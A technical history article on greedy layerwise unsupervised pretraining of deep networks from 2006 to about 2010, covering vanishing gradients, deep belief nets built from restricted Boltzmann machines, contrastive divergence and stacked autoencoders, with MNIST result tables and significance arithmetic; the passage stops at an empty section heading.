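# Greedy layerwise unsupervised pretraining in deep learning, 2006 to 2012, and what replaced it

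## How deep networks were trained before 2006, and why depth did not pay

Greedy layerwise unsupervised pretraining is a method for training neural networks with many layers. It first sets the weights of each layer in turn, from the input upward, using unlabelled data, and then adjusts all the layers together on the labelled task. Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh introduced it in 2006 for a model called a deep belief net. For about five years it was the standard way to train a deep network, meaning one with two or more hidden layers. Between 2010 and 2012, better starting weights, a different kind of unit, a technique called dropout and training on graphics cards made it unnecessary for most tasks with plenty of labels. Its rapid decline, after it seemed to have opened up the field, raises the question of whether progress over the period was continuous.

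From the 1980s researchers could, in principle, use backpropagation to train a network of any depth, but their deeper networks usually did no better than shallow ones. Greedy layerwise pretraining was a response to this problem.

### Layers, weights and backpropagation

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum $s$ through a fixed function $f$. A layer is a set of units that do this side by side on the same inputs. In image recognition, the input is a list of pixel brightnesses, and the output is usually one probability for each category. The network learns by adjusting its weights and biases, and the weights start as small random numbers.

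The function $f$ must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers computes nothing that one linear layer could not. For decades the usual choices were the logistic sigmoid, $f(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Both are saturating units, meaning that their curves flatten out for large positive or negative sums. The sigmoid is steepest at $s = 0$, where its slope is 1/4. At $s = 5$ its output is 0.993 and its slope is below 0.007, so a small change in the incoming weights hardly changes the output.

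To improve a network, the training program needs to know for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input. Each unit $j$ gets an error signal

$$\delta_j = f'(s_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k,$$

where $k$ runs over the units in the layer above and $w_{kj}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$. The derivative of the error with respect to the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is then the output of $i$ times $\delta_j$. The backward sweep costs about as much computation as the forward one. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a historical survey, traced the efficient general form to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, who did not have neural networks in mind. Paul Werbos applied it to them in 1981, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart and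 colleagues made it popular by showing that useful internal representations emerged in the hidden layers.

Stochastic gradient descent uses the derivatives to adjust the weights. It averages the gradients over a small random batch of training examples, then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, explained that small batches work better than averaging over the whole set because the gradient points downhill only locally, so computing it precisely before each step is of little use.

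The goal of training is low error on new examples, the test error, and error on the training examples is only a stand-in for it. A network with enough weights can fit chance patterns in its training set and reach zero training error while doing badly on the test set. A method can therefore help through an optimization effect, which lowers training error, or a regularization effect, which lowers test error without lowering training error. Researchers argued for years about which effect layerwise pretraining had.

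### Vanishing gradients

The formula for the error signal contains the reason why sigmoid networks resist depth. Every layer that the signal crosses on its way down multiplies it by a slope $f'(s)$, and for a sigmoid that slope is at most 1/4. After five layers the slopes alone have multiplied the signal by at most

$$\left(\tfrac14\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

This assumes the best case, in which every unit sits at the steepest point of its curve. If the slopes are nearer 0.1, five layers shrink the gradient to about a hundred-thousandth of its size. With the same learning rate for every layer, the top of the network then learns while the bottom hardly changes.

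The product also includes the weights, and weights of about 4 could in principle cancel the factor of 1/4. But weights that large tend to push the sums away from zero, into the flat parts of the curve. And if the product of weight and slope exceeds one at each layer, the signal explodes instead. In his 1991 diploma thesis, Sepp Hochreiter found that with the standard units, the error signal either decays or explodes exponentially with the number of layers. The tanh unit has a slope of up to 1, so the signal shrinks less at each layer. A suitable scale for the random starting weights also helps, but nobody worked out the widely used rule for that scale until 2010.

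Saturation can also set in during training. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units on small synthetic images of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, and recorded each layer's activity on the same 300 test images throughout training. With four hidden layers of sigmoid units, the outputs of the top hidden layer fell to zero almost at once and began to recover only around the hundredth epoch. With five hidden layers they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio hypothesized that this happens because the lower layers at first apply a random transformation to the image, which is of little use for telling the classes apart. The error then falls fastest if the output layer relies on its biases and the contribution of the top hidden units shrinks to nothing. An output of zero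 is at the flat end of a sigmoid unit's range, so the correction that the lower layers need cannot get through, whereas for a tanh unit it is in the middle of the range, where the signal passes freely. Sigmoid networks that started from pretrained weights did not get stuck.

### What researchers believed about depth

According to Schmidhuber, most neural network applications by the late 1980s used few hidden layers, because extra layers often seemed to bring no benefit. Many practitioners were reassured by a theorem that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. In the decade around 2000, support vector machines, which classify a new example by comparing it with stored training examples, displaced neural networks in many practical applications.

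Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, one of the first papers to follow up the 2006 method, stated the general view that deep networks were "not better, and often worse" than networks with one or two hidden layers. They cited Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), which is weak support. Gerald Tesauro, at IBM, trained networks with one hidden layer or none to play backgammon against themselves. He found that more hidden units helped (the largest network, with 40, won 66.2% of its games against a commercial program), but he did not compare depths. Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had seldom reported the failure of deeper networks because it was a negative result. Their own experiments are better evidence. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with three hidden layers and random starting weights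 misread 2.4% of the test images, compared with 1.9% for a network with one hidden layer.

The belief was probably right as a rule of thumb for fully connected networks of sigmoid or tanh units, but people came to state it more strongly. In *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, Bengio (2009) wrote that nobody had reported successfully training a deep multi-layer network before 2006, with convolutional networks excepted in a footnote. Schmidhuber's survey gives other counterexamples, including feedforward networks up to six layers deep that classified high-dimensional data in 2003.

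### The case for depth

Researchers still wanted deep networks, partly because the brain's visual system processes an image in successive stages, from edges to simple shapes to more complex ones. In theory, depth could also make networks smaller, because some functions that a compact network can represent with many layers require a very large network if it has only a few.

The usual example is parity, which is whether a string of $d$ bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, so the answers for similar strings don't help predict it. A learner that generalizes from nearby examples, such as a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, needs on the order of $2^d$ examples and parameters, or about 18 billion billion for 64 bits.

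A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of $d$ bits with about $d^2$ weights. It has $d$ hidden units, each connected to all the inputs. The first switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the hidden units with alternating signs, +1, −1, +1, and gets 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. A deeper network needs fewer weights. It computes the parity of each neighbouring pair of bits, then the parity of pairs of those results, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 d$ stages and a number of weights proportional to $d$. For 64 bits, the shallow network needs roughly 4,096 weights, while the deeper one needs a small multiple of 64 and six stages of pairing. A recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back to itself as it reads a sequence, needs only a small, fixed number of weights because it can keep a running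 parity as the bits come in.

Learning theory suggests that a function needing fewer weights also needs fewer examples, so the practical hope was that deep networks would learn from less data. But parity makes a weaker case for deep neural networks than its fame suggests. The dramatic results apply to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which need enormous size to compute parity at constant depth. *A Deep Belief Net Learning Problem*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, pointed out that this does not quite prove depth necessary for units that threshold a weighted sum, but treated the result as strongly suggestive. For parity itself, the result does not carry over to such units, since the network with $d$ hidden units is both shallow and small. Even when good weights exist for a deep network, gradient descent may not find them from a random start.

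### Two kinds of network that trained from random weights

Convolutional networks were the main kind of deep network that trained well before 2006. In a convolutional layer, each unit connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the layer detects the same pattern wherever it occurs. The layer therefore has far fewer weights to learn than a fully connected one. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such networks by backpropagation in 1989, and companies used similar ones commercially in the 1990s. Twenty years after the 1989 work, it was still unclear why they trained more easily than fully connected networks. One conjecture was that sparse connections keep the error signal from spreading out and becoming less useful as it passes down through the layers.

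The second exception came from recurrent networks. During backpropagation, a recurrent network that reads a sequence of 1,000 items behaves like a network 1,000 layers deep, so it has an extreme form of the vanishing gradient problem. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its core is a unit whose function $f$ is the identity and whose connection to itself has a fixed weight of 1.0. Because the slope of $f$ and the weight are both 1, an error signal can circulate through the unit for any number of steps without shrinking or growing. Adaptive units around the core learn the nonlinear part of the task. According to Schmidhuber, describing his own group's work, LSTM networks learned to use events from thousands of steps earlier, where previous recurrent networks had failed at gaps of ten steps. In 2009, when pretraining was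 at its height elsewhere, stacks of LSTM networks won three competitions in connected handwriting recognition, in French, Arabic and Farsi.

Both exceptions worked without unlabelled data by changing the architecture, either to keep the error signal from fading or to reduce the amount of learning that depended on it.

### Training one layer at a time

Another way around the problem is to avoid sending the error signal through many layers. Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere did this in 1990 with a supervised method called cascade-correlation. Training starts with no hidden units. When the error stops falling, the program adds one hidden unit and adjusts its incoming weights to maximize the correlation between its output and the remaining error. It then freezes those weights, connects the unit to the output and retrains the output weights. Each new unit receives the network's inputs and the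 outputs of all earlier hidden units, so it makes the network one layer deeper, but the program trains only one layer of weights at a time.

Schmidhuber's neural history compressor, from 1991 and 1992, is a stack of recurrent networks whose first training stage uses no labels. The lowest network learns to predict the next item in a sequence, then passes only the items it fails to predict to the next network, which learns to predict those in turn. No information is lost, because the remaining items can be reconstructed from the predictions. Higher levels process progressively shorter sequences, until ordinary backpropagation with labels becomes feasible at the top level. In a 1993 experiment, this worked on a task that required assigning credit across 1,200 successive steps. The method needs sequences with some local predictability to compress, whereas the LSTM network does not.

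The 2006 method trains an ordinary feedforward network in two stages, the first of them unsupervised. In this stage, the first layer is trained on the raw inputs, without labels, to capture their regularities. That layer is then fixed, its outputs become the training data for the second layer, and so on up. The procedure is greedy because each layer is trained without regard to the layers above it. The early work built the layers from either restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer probabilistic models, or autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input from an internal code. The second stage, fine-tuning, adds a classifier on top and trains the whole network by backpropagation on the labels, starting from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. Every layer therefore gets its own training signal before it has to rely on the weak signal from the top.

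Many of the early tests of this recipe used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so a network takes 784 numbers as input and assigns each image to one of ten classes. Experimenters commonly set aside 10,000 of the training images as a validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and layer sizes. Bengio and colleagues counted differences larger than 0.1 percentage points, or ten test digits, as statistically significant.

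MNIST results are comparable only when the methods had the same information. In the permutation-invariant version of the task, a method may not use the layout of the pixels, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not hurt its results. A convolutional network does use the layout. Some experimenters also enlarge the training set with slightly distorted copies of the digits. A convolutional network by Patrice Simard and colleagues had both advantages when it set a record error rate of 0.4% in 2003, without pretraining. An ordinary network in the same study reached 0.7%.

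## The deep belief net on handwritten digits, 2006

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, tested layerwise training on the permutation-invariant version of MNIST. Their network had three hidden layers and misread 1.25% of the test digits, fewer than the support vector machine and the ordinary neural networks they compared it with. They also wanted a generative model, which gives a probability to every possible image and can produce new images by random sampling. Their network modeled images and labels together, so it could classify an image by finding the label that fitted it best.

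### Explaining away

The starting point was a belief net, which has layers of binary units. Each unit switches on with a probability that depends on the units in the layer above:

$$p(s_i = 1) = \sigma\Big(b_i + \sum_j s_j w_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $s_j$ is the state (0 or 1) of unit $j$ in the layer above, and $b_i$ is the bias of unit $i$. To produce an image, the program sets the top units at random and works down to the pixels. To learn, it must work out which hidden units probably produced a given training image. This is hard because of an effect called explaining away.

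The example in the 2006 paper has two hidden causes, an earthquake and a truck hitting a house, and one visible effect, the house jumping. Each cause has a bias of −10, so its odds of being on are $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The jump unit has a bias of −20 and a weight of +20 from each cause. With neither cause present, the odds of a jump are $e^{-20}$, about 1 in 485 million. With one cause present, the total input is 0, so the house jumps half the time.

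Once the house has jumped, an earthquake alone and a truck alone each have a probability of almost 50%, while the probability of both together is only about 1 in 22,000. Learning that there was an earthquake then makes the truck very unlikely again. The jump has made two independent causes strongly anticorrelated. A program that still treated them as independent would give each a probability of 50%, and therefore both together a probability of 25%.

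With 500 hidden units, an exact calculation would have to weigh $2^{500}$ combinations. Hinton pointed out in his lecture slides, *An efficient way to learn deep generative models*, that the higher layers determine the prior probability of each combination, so a program cannot learn even the lowest weights without knowing the ones above.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) does not suffer from explaining away. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, the connections work equally in both directions, and there are none within a layer. Each joint state of the visible units $v$ and hidden units $h$ has an energy

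$$E(v,h) = -\sum_i a_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_{i,j} v_i h_j w_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are biases. States with low energy are more probable:

$$p(v,h) = \frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v,h} e^{-E(v,h)}.$$

No term in the energy contains two hidden units. Given the visible units, each hidden unit therefore switches on or off independently of the others, and the same holds in the other direction:

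$$p(h_j = 1 \mid v) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij}\Big), \qquad p(v_i = 1 \mid h) = \sigma\Big(a_i + \sum_j h_j w_{ij}\Big).$$

Inferring the hidden units from an image takes one matrix multiplication.

Training adjusts the weights to make the training images more probable. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gave the exact derivative as the difference between two correlations:

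$$\frac{\partial \log p(v)}{\partial w_{ij}} = \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

The data correlation is how often visible unit $i$ and hidden unit $j$ are on together when training images set the visible units. The model correlation is how often they are on together when the RBM generates its own states. If two units are on together more often with training images than in the RBM's samples, training increases the weight between them.

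The data correlation takes little computation to measure, but the model correlation depends on $Z$, which for 784 pixels and 500 hidden units is a sum over $2^{1284}$ states. Alternating Gibbs sampling can estimate the model correlation by updating all the hidden units given the visible ones, then all the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeating until the distribution settles. That may take many rounds, and the sampling would have to be repeated after each change to the weights.

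### Contrastive divergence

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed starting the sampling at a training image and stopping after one round. The result is a slightly altered copy of the image, called a reconstruction, and it takes the place of the model's own samples:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\big(\langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{recon}}\big),$$

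where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. If the model matched the data perfectly, repeated sampling would leave the distribution of images unchanged. Any drift in the first round is an error in the model, and the update reduces it.

A toy RBM shows the arithmetic. It has two visible units, one hidden unit, no biases, and weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. Both visible units are on in the training example.

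1. The hidden unit's total input is 2 − 1 = 1, so it switches on with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Suppose that it does.
2. The visible units then switch on with probabilities σ(2) = 0.881 and σ(−1) = 0.269. Suppose that the first comes on and the second stays off.
3. Given this reconstruction, the hidden unit's input is 2 and its probability is 0.881.
4. Using the hidden unit's probabilities, the data correlations are 0.731 for both weights, and the reconstruction correlations are 0.881 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ changes by 0.1 × (0.731 − 0.881) = −0.015, to 1.985, and $w_2$ changes by 0.1 × 0.731 = +0.073, to −0.927.

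This RBM has only eight joint states, so the exact gradient is easy to calculate. The model correlations are 0.653 and 0.199, which makes the gradient +0.078 for $w_1$ and +0.532 for $w_2$. The shortcut moved $w_1$ the wrong way because a single random reconstruction is noisy. Averaged over all possible reconstructions, it gives +0.081 and +0.531, close to the exact gradient. Even the one noisy update raised the probability of the training example from 24.0% to 24.9%.

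The name comes from the quantity that the rule approximately minimizes,

$$KL(P^0 \,\|\, P^\infty) - KL(P^1 \,\|\, P^\infty).$$

$KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. $P^0$ is the distribution of the data, $P^1$ is the distribution of the one-round reconstructions, and $P^\infty$ is the model's distribution. Each round of sampling brings the distribution closer to $P^\infty$, so the difference is never negative.

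The rule omits one awkward term of this quantity's derivative, the effect of the weights on the reconstructions. To see whether that mattered, Hinton ran the rule on 1,000 random networks with eight visible and four hidden units, small enough for exact calculation. A single update lowered the log probability of the training data in only two of them. Ilya Sutskever and Tijmen Tieleman later found that the rule does not follow the gradient of any function. Hinton's 2010 guide reported their finding but still recommended the rule because it worked well enough in many applications.

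### Adding layers

The greedy algorithm trains a stack of RBMs one at a time. After the first RBM has learned the training images, the program freezes its weights and trains the next RBM on the activity of the first one's hidden units. It repeats this step for each higher layer.

In the finished deep belief net (DBN), the top two layers still form an RBM with two-way connections, while the connections below them run only downward. To generate an image, the program runs Gibbs sampling in the top RBM, then makes one pass down to the pixels. In 2002, Hinton had already trained a second hidden layer on the first layer's feature probabilities to tell digits apart. The 2006 paper added a mathematical argument that extra layers should help and a way to treat the stack as a single model.

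Running an RBM until it settles is equivalent to generating from a belief net that has infinitely many layers, all with the same weights. In that infinite net, the higher layers give combinations of hidden units exactly the probabilities needed to cancel explaining away. Training an RBM therefore amounts to training the bottom weights of a deep net while assuming that all the higher weights are copies of them. The next step of the algorithm drops that assumption and improves the higher weights.

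To prove that this helps, Hinton and colleagues used a lower bound on the log probability of an image. For any distribution $Q(h \mid v)$ over the states of the first hidden layer,

$$\log p(v) \ge \sum_h Q(h \mid v)\big[\log p(h) + \log p(v \mid h)\big] - \sum_h Q(h \mid v)\log Q(h \mid v).$$

The two sides are equal when $Q$ is the true distribution of the hidden states given the image. When the first RBM finishes training it is, because the hidden units of an RBM really are independent given the image. Freezing the weights then fixes $Q$ and $p(v \mid h)$, so the only part of the bound that can still change is

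$$\sum_h Q(h \mid v)\log p(h),$$

which measures how well the layers above predict the activity of the first hidden layer. If the second RBM starts as an upside-down copy of the first, it gives the same $p(h)$ and the bound starts where it was. Maximum-likelihood training on the hidden activity can then only raise it. The log probability of the training data started level with the bound and cannot be below it, so it cannot end lower than it began.

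The guarantee is weaker from the third layer on. The bound still cannot fall, but the log probability now starts above the bound and can fall towards it.

In practice, two shortcuts void even the guarantee on the bound. Contrastive divergence is not maximum likelihood, so an update can make the fit worse. The second RBM also could not start as an upside-down copy of the first, because that would need 784 units in the second hidden layer and the MNIST network had 500. Nothing therefore ensured that the second RBM would reach the level the first had already achieved. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that contrastive divergence removes the guarantee, but still found it reassuring that extra layers must help an imperfect model if each layer trains for long enough.

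Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, measured how much a second layer helps. They estimated $Z$ by starting from an RBM with zero weights, whose $Z$ is easy to compute, and changing it into the trained one in about 15,000 small steps. The estimates were close to the exact values for RBMs with 20 or 25 hidden units, where they could also compute $Z$ exactly. They then trained RBMs with 500 hidden units on MNIST, using different numbers of sampling rounds, and added a second layer of 2,000 units to each. The table gives the average log probability of a test image in nats (natural-log units), where higher is better. The two-layer figures are lower bounds, with an error of about 2 nats.

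| Sampling rounds in training | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −125.5 | −100.6 |
| 3 | −105.5 | −98.3 |
| Up to 25 | −86.3 | −86.2 |

When the first layer was trained with one round of sampling, adding a second layer improved the fit by at least 25 nats. When the first layer was trained carefully, a second layer gave no measurable improvement, and starting it as an upside-down copy of the first gave −86.0, also no clear gain. The second layer seems mainly to have made up for poor training of the first. Training a single layer with more rounds of sampling gave a better model than adding a second layer. These figures measure only how well the model fits the images, so a second layer could still have made the digits easier to classify.

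### The MNIST experiment

The network had 784 pixel inputs and hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Ten label units, one for each digit, connected only to the top hidden layer. The number of weights was

$$784 \times 500 + 500 \times 500 + 500 \times 2{,}000 + 10 \times 2{,}000 = 1{,}662{,}000,$$

or about 1.7 million. The labels entered as extra visible units of the top RBM, which learned to model patterns of 500 features and one active label. In the greedy stage, then, the two lower layers learned from the images alone.

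The network has a lot of weights for 60,000 training images. Hinton and colleagues argued that a generative model can learn many more weights without overfitting because each example provides more information. A label that picks one of ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so 60,000 labels carry only about 200,000 bits, but a generative model also has to account for the pixels. Salakhutdinov and Murray's results fit this argument. The second layer added about a million weights, but the gap between training and test log probability grew only from about 3 nats to about 4.

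In the greedy stage, the program trained each layer for 30 epochs on 44,000 images, in batches with ten examples of each digit. This took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz processor. After this stage, the test error was 2.49%, higher than a well-tuned ordinary network's.

Pretraining had fixed the lower layers before the upper ones existed, so the fine-tuning stage revised all the layers together. It used the up-down algorithm, which gives the lower layers separate weights for the upward and downward directions. On the up-pass, the algorithm uses the upward weights to set the hidden units for a training image, then adjusts the downward weights to reproduce each layer better from the one above. It then runs a few rounds of Gibbs sampling in the top RBM and updates that RBM by contrastive divergence. On the down-pass, it generates activity from the top layer down to the pixels, then adjusts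 the upward weights to recover each layer better from the one below.

Fine-tuning ran for 300 epochs. The number of sampling rounds in the top RBM rose from three to six to ten, and each increase noticeably lowered the error on a validation set of 10,000 images. The network that did best on those images had a test error of 1.39%. Hinton and colleagues then continued training it on all 60,000 images for another 59 epochs, until its training error was as low as it had been on the smaller training set. Training took about a week in total, and the final test error was 1.25%.

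Fine-tuning therefore removed half of the errors left after the greedy stage. The paper includes no run of the up-down algorithm from random weights, so it does not show how much the greedy start contributed to the final result.

To classify a test image, the program made one pass up to the second hidden layer, tried each label in turn and chose the most probable one. For the reported figures, the program passed up the hidden units' probabilities of being on. Switching the units on or off at random instead raised the error by about 0.5 percentage points.

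### How strong the evidence was

Only the last two methods in the table below use the layout of the pixels. All the figures come from the 2006 paper's comparison.

| Method | Extra training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief net, 500-500-2,000 hidden units | No | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | No | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, 500-300 hidden units, weight penalty | No | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, 800 hidden units, early stopping | No | 1.53% |
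| Nearest neighbour, best version | No | 2.8% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | No | 0.95% |
| Convolutional network | Elastic distortions | 0.4% |

The gap between the deep belief net and the support vector machine is 0.15 percentage points, or 15 of the 10,000 test images. The test images are a sample, and another sample would give slightly different error counts. For a classifier with a true error rate $p$, the standard deviation of the count is $\sqrt{10{,}000\,p(1-p)}$, which is about 11 for the deep belief net and 12 for the support vector machine. If the two sets of errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

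$$\sqrt{11.1^2 + 11.7^2} \approx 16.$$

The gap of 15 is thus about 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The gaps to the two backpropagation networks, 26 and 28 errors, are about 1.6 and 1.7 standard errors, also short of the usual threshold of about two.

Assuming independent errors makes the significance test too strict, since both classifiers saw the same test images and probably failed on many of the same ambiguous digits. A paired comparison counts only the images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. For a gap of 15 errors to be significant at the 5% level, the support vector machine would have to misclassify about 104 of the 125 images that the deep belief net got wrong. For a gap of ten, the threshold Bengio and colleagues used for significance, the errors would have to overlap even more.

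To check that they had not stopped training too early, Hinton and colleagues left the network learning very slowly for six more weeks. Its test error fluctuated between 1.12% and 1.31%. That range of 19 images is larger than the gap between the network and the support vector machine. The paper reports only one final network, so the spread between different random starts is unknown.

A larger test set would have made a gap of 0.15 points easier to distinguish from chance. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed 50,000 test digits missing from the published MNIST data. On all 60,000 images, that gap would be about 2.3 standard errors even if the two models' errors were independent.

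The support vector machine was also an established competitor. In 1997 Burges and Schölkopf, in *Improving the accuracy and speed of support vector learning machines*, had reported 1.4% error on 10,000 test digits from NIST, the source of the MNIST images. They cut this to 1.0% by building in the fact that small changes to an image do not change the digit.

Adding distorted copies of the training images reduced error far more than the new method did. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reported in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that it cut an ordinary network's error from 1.6% to 0.7%. Hinton and colleagues had not tried distorted images, partly because their fine-tuning was too slow. Their result was the best in their table for the permutation-invariant task, but well short of the best on MNIST.

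The evidence is stronger on whether a deep, fully connected network can be trained well. The 2006 paper did not include the natural control, a network with three hidden layers trained by backpropagation from random weights. Bengio and colleagues trained one soon afterwards, and its error was 2.4%. The deep belief net's error was 1.25%, a difference of about 115 test images, or six standard errors. The two networks differed in size and training procedure, so the comparison is loose, but sampling error cannot explain a difference that large.

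### Fine-tuning with labels

This experiment used generative fine-tuning, with the up-down algorithm adjusting the network to better model images and labels together. Most later work instead fine-tuned by backpropagation on the labels. Hinton also reports this version in his slides, where a stack with the same hidden layers learned from digits without labels and gentle backpropagation then brought the test error to 1.15%. That is only ten fewer misclassified images than with the generative version, too small a difference to show which is more accurate.

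Hinton argued for the backpropagation version on the grounds that most of the information in the final weights comes from modelling the images. In his account, the network has already learned the features before it uses any labels, so backpropagation starts from weights that already do well at the task and only has to adjust the features slightly. He and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used the same combination of stacked RBMs and backpropagation for deep autoencoders in 2006.

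Fine-tuning with backpropagation starts from the RBMs' upward weights and discards the rest of the generative model. A simpler kind of layer might therefore supply starting weights that work just as well.

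## Stacked autoencoders, 2006 to 2010

A few months after the deep belief net appeared, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal replaced its RBMs with autoencoders, an older kind of network that involves no sampling or sum over states. The stacked autoencoders did almost as well on MNIST. The group wanted to find out why Hinton's method worked, and they thought three parts of it were important: training one layer at a time, giving each layer an unsupervised objective that preserves information about the input, and then fine-tuning the whole network on the task of interest.

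### An autoencoder as a layer

An autoencoder layer turns an input $x$ into a code $h$, then tries to rebuild the input from the code:

$$h = \sigma(b + Wx), \qquad p = \sigma(c + W^{\top}h).$$

$W$ is the weight matrix, $b$ and $c$ are biases, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to pixel $i$ being on. The loss is the cross-entropy between the input and its reconstruction,

$$R(x) = -\sum_i \big[x_i \log p_i + (1-x_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

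A pixel that is on adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the network gives it 0.1. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is unlikely to vanish because the error signal passes through only two layers of weights. When the loss stops falling, the program discards $c$, freezes $W$ and $b$, and trains the next autoencoder to reconstruct the codes that the first one produces.

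The formula for $h$ is the same as for an RBM's hidden probabilities, so the two methods produce the same kind of network with different starting weights. *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) also relates their training rules by writing the exact gradient for an RBM as an infinite series. One round of contrastive divergence estimates the first two terms from a random sample. The gradient of the reconstruction loss approximates the first term alone, without sampling, so it is less noisy but more biased. In the paper's experiments, training each layer with both updates gave a test error of 1.09% on MNIST, compared with 1.20% for RBMs and 1.41% for autoencoders. On six other test sets, the mixture beat the RBMs by an average of 0.1 percentage points.

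An autoencoder layer with at least as many hidden units as inputs can reach a low loss by copying its input. Suppose each sigmoid hidden unit reads a single pixel with a weight of 0.01. Its output is 0.5025 if the pixel is on and 0.5 if it is off, and a very large decoding weight can turn that small difference into a good reconstruction. The code is then essentially a copy of the input and does not help the next layer. The Montreal group used the same weight matrix for encoding and decoding, which rules out this combination of small and large weights, though large weights alone can still copy binary inputs. Bengio and colleagues found that layers at least as wide as their inputs still gave good results. They guessed that a penalty on large weights and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent kept training away from the copying solution.

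In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues discouraged copying by instead making each code unit inactive for most inputs. They used the learned weights to initialize the first layer of a convolutional network. With 600,000 extra distorted digits for training, pretraining cut that network's MNIST error from 0.49% to 0.39%, a difference of ten test images, according to the lecture slide *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*.

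### The comparison on MNIST

The Montreal experiment compared several ways of setting the starting weights of a network with three hidden layers, each followed by the same kind of fine-tuning with labels. The table gives the figures from Larochelle and colleagues, who reported the results to two decimals and added the row for logistic autoregression.

| Network | Training error | Validation error | Test error |
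|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, RBM pretraining | 0% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Three hidden layers, autoencoder pretraining | 0% | 1.31% | 1.41% |
| Three hidden layers, logistic autoregression pretraining | 0% | 1.65% | 1.85% |
| Three hidden layers, greedy pretraining with labels | 0% | 1.74% | 2.04% |
| Three hidden layers, random start | 0.004% | 2.07% | 2.40% |
| One hidden layer, random start | 0% | 1.91% | 1.93% |

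Autoencoder pretraining reduced the deep network's errors from 240 with a random start to 141, which was 52 fewer than the shallow network made. Pretraining with RBMs gave 21 fewer errors than pretraining with autoencoders. That difference is above the group's own threshold for significance, but tuning could change the figures by about as much. In the first version of the paper, a technical report from August 2006, the two methods tied at 1.4% error, and Bengio and colleagues noted that they had run fewer experiments with RBMs because RBMs were slower to train.

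All the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so they differed only in how well they generalized. A further test with only 20 units in the top layer made this interpretation less certain and contributed to a long dispute over whether pretraining also helped optimization.

Larochelle and colleagues also varied the network's depth on a harder task, in which each digit is rotated by a random angle. The training set had 10,000 images and the test set 50,000, so the 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.3 percentage points.

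| Hidden layers | Random start | Autoencoders | RBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.22% | 11.43% | 10.47% |
| 2 | 10.63% | 9.88% | 9.54% |
| 3 | 11.98% | 9.22% | 8.80% |
| 4 | 11.73% | 9.20% | 8.83% |

When the network started from random weights, adding a third layer made it worse. With either kind of pretraining, the third layer helped and a fourth made no difference. Pretraining also lowered the error of the network with a single hidden layer by about four percentage points, so depth accounts for only part of the gain. Extra weights alone do not explain the benefit of depth. An RBM-pretrained network with three layers of 1,000 units had an error of 9.38% with about 2.8 million parameters, while one with a single layer of 4,000 units had an error of 10.47% with about 3.2 million.

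Training the layers strictly in order turned out to matter less than giving each layer its own objective. Bengio and colleagues trained all the RBMs in a stack at the same time, with each one modeling only its own input and ignoring the layers above. This worked at least as well as training them one at a time, and it required only one decision about when to stop.

### Pretraining each layer with labels

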